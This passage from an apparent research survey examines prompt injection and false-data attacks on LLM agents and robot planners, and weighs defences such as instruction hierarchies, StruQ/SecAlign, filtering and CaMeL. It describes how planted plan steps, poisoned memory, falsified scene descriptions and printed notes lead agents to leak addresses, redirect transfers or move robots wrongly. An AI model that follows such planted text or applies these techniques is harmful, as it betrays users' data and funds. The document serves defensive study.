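| Give a chosen answer to a question of opinion | 70.7% | 94.7% | Not tested |

The first row shows the main pattern: Agent-E never sent private data when the step was clearly unrelated to the task, but did so more than half the time when the step seemed to follow from it. In the paper's example, a user wants a recipe. Looking up nearby restaurants that serve the dish seems like a reasonable addition, and finding the nearest one gives the agent a reason to fetch the user's address. In the next step, the agent sends the address to the attacker.

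On opinion questions, however, even unrelated steps usually succeeded. Agent-E, for example, named a pop song as the most influential technology product. It had no fact to check that answer against, whereas it did have one when a planted step told it to name the wrong country as the world's most populous. Whether a planner can reject a planted step seems to depend on having something definite to compare it with.

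A second test used 45 ordinary web tasks, and the attacks targeted private data in each one. Without defences, both planted web content and altered plans succeeded more than 80% of the time. Patlan and colleagues then marked retrieved text as data and added safety rules to the agents' instructions. On Agent-E, planted web content then succeeded far less often. Linked steps placed directly in the plan still succeeded 46% of the time, and linked entries in Browser-use's history succeeded 63% of the time. This is unsurprising because a warning about web pages gives an agent no reason to distrust its own plan.

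Browser-use also accepted unrelated entries 19% of the time, so a separate planner probably helps. But the two agents differ in other ways, and both relied on GPT-4o. Early experiments suggested that models with stronger reasoning would do better. In the attack, a language model wrote each foreign step to suit what the agent had done so far, which is harder to resist than a fixed text.

Relevance is a weak test for verifying plans. A checker that only tests whether a step has some connection to the user's task would approve many of the steps that fooled Agent-E. A better test is whether the task requires sending the user's address to that particular site.

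### From planted text to stored memory in real products

An attacker doesn't always need direct access to an agent's storage. In an earlier research demonstration, Patlan and several of the same colleagues attacked ElizaOS, a platform for agents that handle cryptocurrency, by planting instructions in a conversation history shared across users. The agent retrieved this history in later sessions and sent other users' transfers to the attacker's wallet. The planted text thus affected the agent's later plans for people who had never seen it.

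Other researchers reported weaknesses in shipped products in 2025. Chaikin and Sahib, writing for the browser company Brave, described indirect prompt injection in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. Reddy and Gujral described EchoLeak, which they called the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to click on anything. Such reports show that a product was vulnerable at the time, but they are weak evidence of how often criminals use these attacks.

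### What people plant on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of how common prompt injections are on the web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to exclude pages such as tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

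Website operators had placed 81% of these on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that others had supplied to the sites, such as job adverts, and about 2% were in comments and similar posts.

Khodayari and colleagues examined 15,387 injections, including further cases from two other search services. More than half were meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. Around a quarter were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material, and a fifth were meant to expose automated visitors, for example with an instruction for any AI to include a particular word in its reply. Some had more than one aim. Much of this looks like a dispute between website owners and the companies that scrape their pages. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or an agent's hidden instructions.

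About 10% tried to improve someone's reputation. They promoted products, demanded positive reviews or, in 48 cases, recommended a job candidate to an automated screening system. The job-candidate cases are the closest to task tampering, because the screening agent's user wants it to assess the candidate.

The injections are often long-lived. The researchers found archived copies from a year earlier for some of the affected pages, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection. Khodayari and colleagues also cite Google's finding that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

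To test whether the planted text worked, 13 models were asked to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page in four formats. Small models followed the planted text in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text. Models from closed commercial providers did so in 0.6% of runs across all formats. Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because it removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. Rates for some other formats were low partly because some pages were too long for the model to process. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

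These rates are reassuring about crude commands, but the models only had to write summaries and had no tools to misuse. The search looked for familiar command phrases, so it's unsurprising that 99% of the injections it found tried to replace the model's task. It would have missed a seller's false claim about a camera's shutter or a buyer's invented repair allowance. The crawl also leaves out private emails and most pages behind a login, where agents do much of their consequential work. The study therefore can't show how many false claims people have planted for agents to believe.

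## Exploits shown in robot planners

In many robots, a language model plans from a written description of the surroundings, which other components produce from camera images, maps and the results of earlier actions. A false entry in that description can send the robot to the wrong object even when the user's request is unchanged. A software agent can often check a false claim against another source, but a robot's planner may have only the description.

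### Why a false entry reads as fact

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, write the description at step t as

S_t = ⟨O_t, R_t, Q_t, F_t⟩

O_t lists the objects and their attributes, and R_t lists the relations between them, such as a cup being on a table. Q_t covers what the robot can do with each object and any rules about the order of the task's stages. F_t records how earlier actions went. The planner combines S_t with the user's instruction U to produce a plan, A_t = π(U, S_t). Separate software called the executor then turns the plan into movements.

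A planted command has to compete with U, but a false entry only changes the facts to which the planner applies U. If the description mislabels a tomato as bread, a planner following an instruction to fetch the bread will send the robot to the tomato. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares several authors with the state-text study, calls this a failure of "fact integrity" as opposed to "instruction integrity". Only 4 of the 58 attacks it catalogues directly target the robot's record of the world, while 29 target its cameras and other sensors.

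Asking who has the authority to settle the question helps less here than in the refund dispute, because the attacker has falsified the record itself. The component that reports the cup's location is authorized to do so, but the planner needs a second source, such as a camera image, to discover that the report is wrong.

### The state-text study

Liu, Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who chooses a goal in advance and can change a few entries that bear on it. The goal might be to swap the target object, change the destination, add an action or alter how the robot recovers from a failure. The attacker can't change the instruction, the model, the executor or the room. They also can't add a separate command or revise the goal after seeing what the planner does.

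The tests used three simulated environments. In ProgPrompt, the model writes household chores as short programs. In VoxPoser, it guides a robot arm that moves objects, and in AI2-THOR, it acts in furnished rooms. The researchers ran three versions of each task, one with the original description, one with harmless extra text that matched the attack in length and style, and one with the false entries. They scored plans and outcomes separately, counting a plan as corrupted if it adopted the attacker's goal and an outcome as corrupted if the simulated room met that goal at the end. For comparison, they planted ordinary commands with the same goals in the same part of the planner's input.

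With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the planner, false entries corrupted 99.12% of plans and 45.75% of outcomes on average, compared with 80.49% and 34.62% for planted commands. The averages for false entries were 79.06% of plans and 46.44% of outcomes with GPT-5.6-luna, and 97.04% and 47.77% with Qwen-3.6-Plus. The averages hide a lot of variation:

| Planner | Environment | Tasks completed without attack | Plans corrupted by false entries | Outcomes corrupted by false entries | Plans corrupted by planted commands |
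|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ProgPrompt | 45% | 100% | 47% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | VoxPoser | 25% | 97% | 42% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AI2-THOR | 69% | 100% | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | ProgPrompt | 37% | 98% | 64% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | VoxPoser | 39% | 91% | 41% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | AI2-THOR | 70% | 48% | 34% | 7% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | ProgPrompt | 30% | 91% | 44% | 29% |
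| Qwen-3.6-Plus | VoxPoser | 41% | 100% | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | AI2-THOR | 69% | 100% | 50% | 6% |

In the AI2-THOR tests, Qwen-3.6-Plus and GPT-5.6-luna both ignored nearly all the planted commands, but Qwen-3.6-Plus accepted the false entries every time and GPT-5.6-luna accepted about half of them. A planner's resistance to commands was evidently a poor guide to whether it would accept a false description.

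Longer input alone is unlikely to have disrupted the planners, because DeepSeek completed the original tasks at least as often with harmless text added as without it. On ProgPrompt, however, harmless text raised Qwen's success on ordinary tasks from 30% to 51%, which Liu, Wang and colleagues don't explain. Either the extra text contained something useful or these success rates are noisy.

False information did not always corrupt the plans. The share of corrupted plans fell from 100% to 12.5% when the false information no longer suited the kind of entry that held it, and to 37.5% when the false entries were no longer kept consistent with one another. This is mildly encouraging for defenders, since an attacker who controls only one component may struggle to keep the whole description consistent.

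Some of these "facts" are also close to instructions, much like the false refund policy. A false rule about which stage of a task must come first specifies what the planner should do next. The study doesn't report success separately for each kind of entry, so it's unclear whether false locations mislead the planner as effectively as false rules.

The percentages cover only tasks that the robot completed without an attack, which for DeepSeek were between 25% and 69% of the total. This sensibly avoids counting ordinary failures as attacks, but it leaves small samples. The VoxPoser percentages for DeepSeek are consistent with only 38 counted runs. The researchers also discarded any attacker's goal that the simulated room couldn't support, so an attacker who knew less about the room would presumably do worse.

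### Why about half the corrupted plans fail

Even if a planner adopts the attacker's goal, the robot can fail to achieve it. The object may be out of reach, or a precondition may be missing, as when the plan puts something in a closed microwave. Some plans leave out a necessary step or call for an action the robot can't perform. Liu, Wang and colleagues list these causes but don't count how often each occurred.

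They suggest that false entries work better than commands partly because the resulting plans fit the environment and are easier to carry out. Their figures offer limited support for this. With DeepSeek, 46% of the plans corrupted by false entries led to the attacker's outcome, compared with 43% of those corrupted by commands. Nearly all the advantage came from false entries corrupting plans more often.

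GPT-5.6-luna adopted the attacker's goal less often than the other two models, but about 59% of its corrupted plans worked, so its share of corrupted outcomes was nearly the same as theirs. It is unclear why its corrupted plans worked so often. Better planning skill may not explain it, since its success on ordinary tasks was barely higher than DeepSeek's.

These robots also fail many legitimate tasks, so the gap between plans and outcomes is not a safety feature. Improvements that help them finish those tasks would probably help them finish the attacker's as well. Even a failed attack can change a robot's behavior. For example, the robot may pick up the wrong object and then fail to deliver it.

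The size of the change in behaviour is a poor indicator of whether an attack worked. On ProgPrompt, planted commands altered DeepSeek's sequence of actions more than false entries did, but produced the attacker's outcome less often. In one successful run, the user asked the robot to put a book in a particular place, but it put a cup there instead. The rest of the sequence looked normal, so a monitor for erratic behaviour could easily miss the attack.

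The gap can also nearly disappear. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) planted text in the task instructions or observations of a simulated kitchen robot run by GPT-4o-mini. When the goal was to break two objects, the robot completed almost every harmful action it attempted, with an average difference of 0.02 between the two rates. Breaking a mug takes little preparation, and they counted actions chosen one at a time, whereas Liu, Wang and colleagues judged whole plans.

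Longer goals were harder to achieve through planted observations. The robot completed an average of 63% of the two-action goal, but only 15% of a four-step goal that ended with a knife shut in a microwave. In this system, the planted observation reached the module that picks the next action but not the one that divides the task into subtasks. The second module therefore kept producing legitimate subtasks. Text planted in the task instruction reached both modules, and the robot then completed between 35% and 60% of the longer goal. There were only five runs per condition, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

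### How an attacker might reach the description

The biggest assumption in the state-text study is that the attacker can already alter the description. Liu, Wang and colleagues don't say how the attacker would do this. Their rates therefore measure what happens after such a breach and don't show how likely one is.

The test on a physical robot has the same limitation. The user told a humanoid robot to follow a set route once and return to its starting point. With an altered description, it left the route partway and headed for a computer. But the robot sent no camera images to its planner, so the researchers wrote both the honest and the false description by hand. The test shows that a false description can lead to a physical movement, but not that an outsider could have produced the description.

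Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, tested an attack that uses false range readings to mislead a robot's planner. Software divides the readings into eight directions, writes a short description of which are clear, and puts it directly into the planner's standing instructions. When Dorzhiev fed the software false readings, the planner, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made the attacker's intended move in all 30 runs of each of three variants. In one variant, the description correctly listed the way ahead as clear, but the robot stopped because the other seven directions appeared blocked.

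This attack needs access to the robot's internal messaging system, which many installations leave without authentication. Dorzhiev acknowledges that an attacker with such access could command the wheels directly. Falsifying the robot's surroundings is easier to conceal, because the logs would show a robot responding sensibly to obstacles. The 100% rate is less surprising than it looks, because stopping is reasonable when nearly everything seems blocked, and the planner had no second sensor to check against.

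An attacker outside the system has to use what the robot can see or hear, and these attacks have much more mixed results. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put printed notes on a table where a robot was to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. The planners, which read photographs directly, produced the attacker's plan in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The study evaluated only the plans, so these figures don't measure outcomes.

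Notes that looked like ordinary labels for a basket or a drop-off point never worked. Notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system worked between 57% and 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the user phrased the task. One of the most successful was a false notice that the correct basket was out of service, which misinformed the planner about its available actions. It worked on GPT-4o in 89% of trials and on Gemini in 82%, but on Qwen in only 3%.

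A bland false fact written on a piece of paper can fail completely, although false entries in a state description nearly always succeeded. The experiments differ too much to settle why. One likely reason is that a planner can identify a note as just a note, whereas a state description looks like the robot's own knowledge. The user had also named the correct basket or stated the sorting rule, which gave the planner information to check the label against. But stating the rule didn't always help. Notes that proposed a different sorting rule failed every time when the user only named a basket, but worked in 20% of GPT-4o trials and 38% of Gemini trials when the user had stated the original rule.

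False claims may also be more effective when the planner cannot check them. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) added false safety alerts to the audio log of a simulated home robot. Alerts about a spill or an approaching child, which the camera image could contradict, stopped the robot about 2% of the time. A report of an overheating motor, which no camera could confirm or refute, stopped it 10.9% of the time. These rates pool several models and defences, and the difference is only suggestive, since an overheating motor may simply sound more urgent.

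### Planners that invent objects with no attacker present

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that planners often don't notice when the description of a scene doesn't fit the task. It tested 12 models on 2,574 prompts in which the two disagreed. The tests involved no attacker and no attempt to deceive. Each model had to produce a formal statement of the goal, such as which object should end up where.

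There were four kinds of mismatch: the task mentioned an irrelevant object that wasn't in the scene, the scene lacked an object the task needed, the scene used a synonym for an object's name, or the scene lacked everything the task needed. The last kind caused the most errors. In VirtualHome, a household simulator, the models included between 20% and 71% of the missing objects in their goals, with GPT-4o including 61%. Rates were much lower in BEHAVIOR, the other simulator, where the tasks describe simple movements and leave less to infer.

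Two small reasoning models identified that the washing machine wasn't on the list, but then inferred that the task implied one. Other models invented no objects but still produced bad plans, such as turning on the shower because there was no washing machine. Among answers with no invented objects, the five larger models that Chakraborty and colleagues examined declined the impossible task or returned an empty plan only 17% to 74% of the time. Telling three smaller models exactly which objects were missing helped, but 25% to 42% of the missing objects still appeared in the revised goals.

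The study examines only the goal and never runs the robot, and the models it tested are now old. It also counts the use of "bucket" for a listed "pail" as an invented object, which is a much smaller mistake than naming a dishwasher that isn't there.

The planners in *HEAL* gave too little weight to a true description, while those that Liu, Wang and colleagues attacked in the state-text study gave too much weight to a false one. Both sets of planners tried to complete the task with whatever they had and seldom checked whether the instruction and the description were consistent. A second model that checks the plan against the same description could easily repeat the mistake. Even if it caught every invented object, it would still approve a plan that followed correctly from a false entry.

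## The view that models should learn to tell commands from data

One view is that these exploits work because models follow instructions in text they should treat only as data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to early payphones, which sent voices and control signals over the same line. A caller could make free calls by playing a 2600 Hz tone into the handset, because the network treated it as a signal from the phone itself. Engineers fixed this by separating the signals from the voices. Language models have no such separation, and *StruQ* proposes training them to separate commands from data. An agent trained this way could still take the amount from an electricity bill, but it would ignore a line in the bill telling it to forward the user's emails.

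OpenAI is the clearest current supporter of this view. Its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) traces prompt injection and several other safety failures to one root cause, that "the model may follow the wrong instruction". Researchers at Meta and UC Berkeley, some of whom also worked on StruQ, take a similar position. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a powerful way to reduce these attacks.

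Neither group thinks it will be enough. *Meta-SecAlign* acknowledges that prompt injection is not solved, and Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

### Marking text and repeating the request

The cheapest methods leave the model as it is and change what it reads. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe a method from Microsoft in which software alters outside text to make it look different. The system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model not to obey anything in that text. There are three versions:

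- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so the mark runs through the whole text.
- Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can still read.

The original tests planted commands to reply with a single keyword, and GPT-3.5 Turbo followed more than half of them on a summarising task. Delimiting roughly halved the rate, datamarking reduced it to about 3%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on four language tests, but encoding badly impaired GPT-3.5 Turbo, which often misread the encoded text. These models are now old, and a demand for one keyword is a very plain command.

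Hines and colleagues, who invented Spotlighting, advise against its delimiting version, partly because an attacker who learns the symbols can imitate them. But Zhang and colleagues tested that version against their refund-style attacks, so their results don't cover the versions that Hines and colleagues recommend.

It's also unclear how much Spotlighting helps a model tell where text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a variant that inserts a marker after every eight characters of an email. The variant worked mainly by breaking up the words that trigger an attack, which presumably helps less when an attack has no such words.

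Sandwich is simpler still. The software repeats the user's request after each tool result, so the request is the last thing the model reads before it decides what to do. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) found in *IH-Challenge* that this made OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini more robust but slightly less capable. Once they had trained the model to rank its instructions, add-ons of this kind improved robustness only a little and reduced capability more.

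### Training models to rank their sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed training models to follow a ranking of sources, an early version of the ranking in OpenAI's *Model Spec*.

The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the ones above it, as when a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction when the two conflict. For web browsing, they had another model plant commands in search results, then trained the main model to give the answer it would have given without those commands.

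Guo and colleagues express the ranking as a rule:

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if B_{i−1} ∩ C_i ≠ ∅; otherwise B_i = B_{i−1}

B_0 is the set of all possible responses, and C_i is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i. The model works down the ranking and narrows its options at each step. If no remaining response would satisfy the next set of instructions, it ignores them. For example, if the user asks for a one-word answer and a web page contains an instruction to write a paragraph, the model ignores the instruction on the page.

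Read literally, the rule would allow a planted command that nobody with more authority had forbidden, such as one to copy a stranger into an email. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by having the model ignore every instruction in a tool output. But that policy also prevents the model from carrying out requests such as the one to do whatever Alice asked for in her email.

Each of Guo and colleagues' training tasks pairs a simple high-ranked instruction, such as "never reveal the PIN", with a blank space for a lower-ranked message. An attacking model writes this message, tests it on the model in training and revises it. The model in training then answers several times. A short program checks which answers obeyed the high-ranked instruction, and training reinforces those.

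The model could learn to refuse anything that looks suspicious, so the researchers included harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones and counted refusing them as a failure. Without these requests, the model's average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

The trained model resisted 100% of the attacks in OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, up from 44% before training. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test, it improved only from 88% to 91%. Its scores on science and mathematics questions barely changed, but its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. The internal test uses a fixed set of attacks, so new attacks could work despite the perfect score. In another test, on the training tasks, people who could keep refining their attacks succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%.

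Ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes a model give more influence to anything with a privileged label, so software that mislabels a stranger's text as a system message gives the stranger that influence. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that current models learn fewer than five fixed ranks, and that it's unclear whether they can handle more. More ranks wouldn't be enough, because a source's authority varies with the decision.

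### Training on structured and preference data

StruQ uses only two ranks, prompt and data, but adds a safeguard outside the model. Ordinary software puts reserved markers around the two parts and deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker can't use them to fake the start of a new request. The researchers train the model on clean examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data, and in both cases the correct answer responds only to the prompt.

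In 2024 tests on two small models, hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time, but attacks refined by an algorithm with access to the models' internals still succeeded more than half the time. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, thought this was because the models had seen only good answers and had never learned which answers to avoid. They therefore trained models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In an example from *Meta-SecAlign*, the user asks for a recipe, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is a recipe, and the rejected answer is about yoga.

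Training on such pairs minimises this loss:

L = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Here x is the input, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the original model does. β is a scaling factor, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model in training becomes more likely than the original model to give the recipe and less likely to discuss yoga.

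SecAlign at first seemed to cost nothing in ordinary performance, but that finding didn't hold for agents. *Meta-SecAlign* reports these results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Training | AgentDojo tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo attack success | WASP tasks completed without attack | WASP attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 14.7% | 62.2% | 2.4% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% | 45.9% | 1.2% |
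| Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 1.9% | 59.5% | 0% |

SecAlign blocked every AgentDojo attack, but this means little because the agent completed only 6.2% of legitimate tasks. The original training had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the agent returned an empty response.

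Chen and colleagues fixed this by putting about half of the extra instructions at the beginning of the data and by training on the model's own answers instead of an outdated model's. The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% occurred only with this version of Llama, and three other models lost between one and two percentage points on AgentDojo. The episode is a good reason to test a defence on the work the agent will actually do. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) had also found that StruQ and SecAlign somewhat impaired ordinary performance, contrary to the original claims.

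### Finding commands and removing them

Another approach is to stop commands from reaching the agent. A classifier, often a small model trained for the purpose, gives each piece of outside text a risk score, and the software rejects anything above a threshold. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, point out that developers must keep retraining the classifier as attacks change, and that when it misses an attack, the agent receives the whole text.

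A removal filter deletes the suspicious part and passes on the rest. One example is the isolator in DRIFT, a larger defence that also checks the agent's plan. The isolator is a language model that reads each tool result and masks any instructions that conflict with the user's request. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with two agents, it completely removed 53% to 60% of the planted texts examined and masked legitimate material in fewer than 5% of runs. It was much better at finding false objectives than false claims about the current state.

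Yu and colleagues select the data the agent needs rather than look for what might be harmful. Before a tool call, a language model specifies what data the call should return, in what format and within what limits. After the call, it extracts only the data that fit this description. If the agent needs an email address, it receives the address but not the comments field of the contact record, where an attacker might have planted text.

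This doesn't work when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. Yu and colleagues then show the text to a model, and if it responds with a tool call, the model deletes the passage that prompted the call. Together, the two steps kept average attack success on AgentDojo below 1% with three open models, though the agents completed only a moderate share of their tasks.

All the attacks in that test were commands. The second step would also remove legitimate instructions.

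### Why the approach appeals

None of these methods requires a developer to redesign the agent. Marking and Sandwich need only a few lines of code, and a model trained to tell commands from data costs no more to run than one without that training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents completed 95.3% of honest tasks without a defence and at least 98% with Spotlighting, Sandwich or DRIFT's isolator, so none of the three seems to have hindered the agents. The agent can also keep changing its plan as it reads, which matters for context-dependent tasks.

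Training can even make a model better at treating commands as ordinary text. When asked to paraphrase sentences that contained instructions, Llama-3.3-70B did so correctly 19.8% of the time before Meta-SecAlign training and 78.9% afterwards. Before the training, it often carried out the instructions instead.

Khodayari and colleagues searched the public web and found that plain commands are also a large part of the known problem. A defence that stops only these is still worth having, especially when it takes so few resources. But Wang and colleagues found that defences working on the text alone were efficient but not robust against more sophisticated attacks.

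### False claims contain no command to ignore

The buyer in the refund dispute only needs the agent to treat the evidence as data and believe it. An agent that perfectly separates commands from data can therefore still add the invented $175 repair allowance. Under Guo and colleagues' rule, a claim about what the order record leaves out is not an instruction, so there is no C_i for the model to reject. Tool result parsing has the same limitation, because $1,074.99 is a correctly formatted amount within a plausible range.

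Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to both marking and training. They add that both methods rely on the model to tell commands from data, and that neither stops a bad tool call if the model fails to do so. Liu, Tang and Tung's experiments support the objection, since false criteria for spam still misled small models trained with StruQ or SecAlign.

OpenAI has conceded much of this. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Outside researchers reported one such attack in 2025, in which an email about a company restructuring falsely claimed that the assistant was already authorised to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests. OpenAI acknowledges that catching such an attack is as hard for a classifier as detecting a lie,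 often without the necessary context.

OpenAI replies that training still stops most of the attacks it knows of, and that other controls can limit the damage from the rest. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a mechanism called Safe Url either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. OpenAI compares this to an employer who expects some customers to lie and so limits the refunds a customer service worker can give.

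OpenAI also uses automated attackers to find new weaknesses, then trains updated models to resist them, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. In principle, it could train models to resist false claims in the same way, but the training examples would have to teach the model which source to rely on for each question. The examples in StruQ, SecAlign and IH-Challenge teach it only which instruction to follow.

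The reply is fairly convincing for data theft, because an attacker who deceives the agent still has to get the information out. It is weaker for task tampering. The inflated refund reveals no secret and goes through the platform's own payment tool, so Safe Url would not catch it. A general limit on refunds would cap the loss, but $1,074.99 might well fall below it. Comparing the payment with the order record would catch the extra $175, but that checks the action and doesn't depend on whether the model can tell commands from data.

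## The view that the plan should be fixed before untrusted text is read

Some researchers assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and try to design the agent so that this does little damage. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that training alone can achieve this, and point out that deliberately altered pictures can still fool image classifiers after a decade of work. Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, similarly argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

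### Why planning first helps

If the planner writes the whole list of tool calls from the user's request, q, before the agent opens anything, then in Weng and colleagues' notation the plan depends on q but not on C_t. An attacker who alters an item in C_t therefore can't change the plan, no matter how persuasive the planted text is or how bad the model is at recognising it.

In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe. Text planted in a calendar entry can change what the email says, but it can't add a third call or change the recipient, which the planner took from the request.

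Many of the exploits described earlier needed the agent to take a step the user had not requested. For example, Triedman and colleagues' fake error message worked because a system asked to open a file also ran it. A plan written only from the request to open the file would not include running it. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend checking the plan before execution and not changing it afterward.

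The plan can also be a program, with branches, loops and calls to other models. The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL.

### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the agent between two models. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools and whose answers are stored in named variables. The privileged model can pass these variables to a tool without seeing what they contain.

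The CaMeL paper identifies a gap in the earlier design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address with their own. The agent then carries out the planned steps in order but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL therefore controls values as well as steps:

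1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from a piece of text, it calls the quarantined model and specifies the type of answer, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. It also tracks which values the program derived from which others.
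5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. Policies are short Python functions that someone has written in advance.

Willison traces a harmless request through the system. The user asks the agent to find Bob's address in their latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The program has three steps:

| Step | Result | Where the values come from |
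|---|---|---|
| Fetch the latest email | The email's text, which the planner never sees | An outside source |
| Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address | A single email address | The email, so the address is also untrusted |
| Send the reminder to that address | A policy check, then a sent email | The request for the subject and body, the email for the recipient |

In this example, the policy always allows the agent to fetch an email but lets it send one only to a trusted recipient. If Bob's address is already trusted under the user's policies, the agent sends the reminder without interrupting the user. Otherwise, the system can ask the user to approve it.

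Suppose the email contains a planted command to forward the user's inbox. Even if the command fools the quarantined model, the model can return only an email address, and the program has no forwarding step. If the planted text instead gives the attacker's address as Bob's, the program runs as written until the policy check. The policy won't recognise the address, so the user has to notice that it's wrong.

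The CaMeL paper acknowledges two weaknesses of this approach. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and people who must approve too many actions may start approving everything.

Dividing the work between models also improves privacy. Reading an email is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that provides the planner then never sees the email.

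### What tests of CaMeL found

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that, in their results, CaMeL eliminated nearly all of the benchmark's attacks with comparable task performance.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a group that includes Shumailov, provide detailed figures for newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of two to four specialised agents, each team led by an orchestrator, and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and configuration. They used no policies on values, so the results measure the protection that comes from fixing the program:

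| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the evidence comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the attacks rarely or never worked on the other three models even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero attack success rate may reflect only the attacks in this benchmark.

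The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the way agents pass messages to each other. In a separate demonstration, a user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of the job applicants in a database. One agent fetches the records, the quarantined model summarises them, and the orchestrator puts the summary in a message to a notification agent. Text planted in the database survives in the summary. That text never reaches the orchestrator's planner, but the notification agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planner adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outsider. This happens even though all three agents run CaMeL and follow their own rules.

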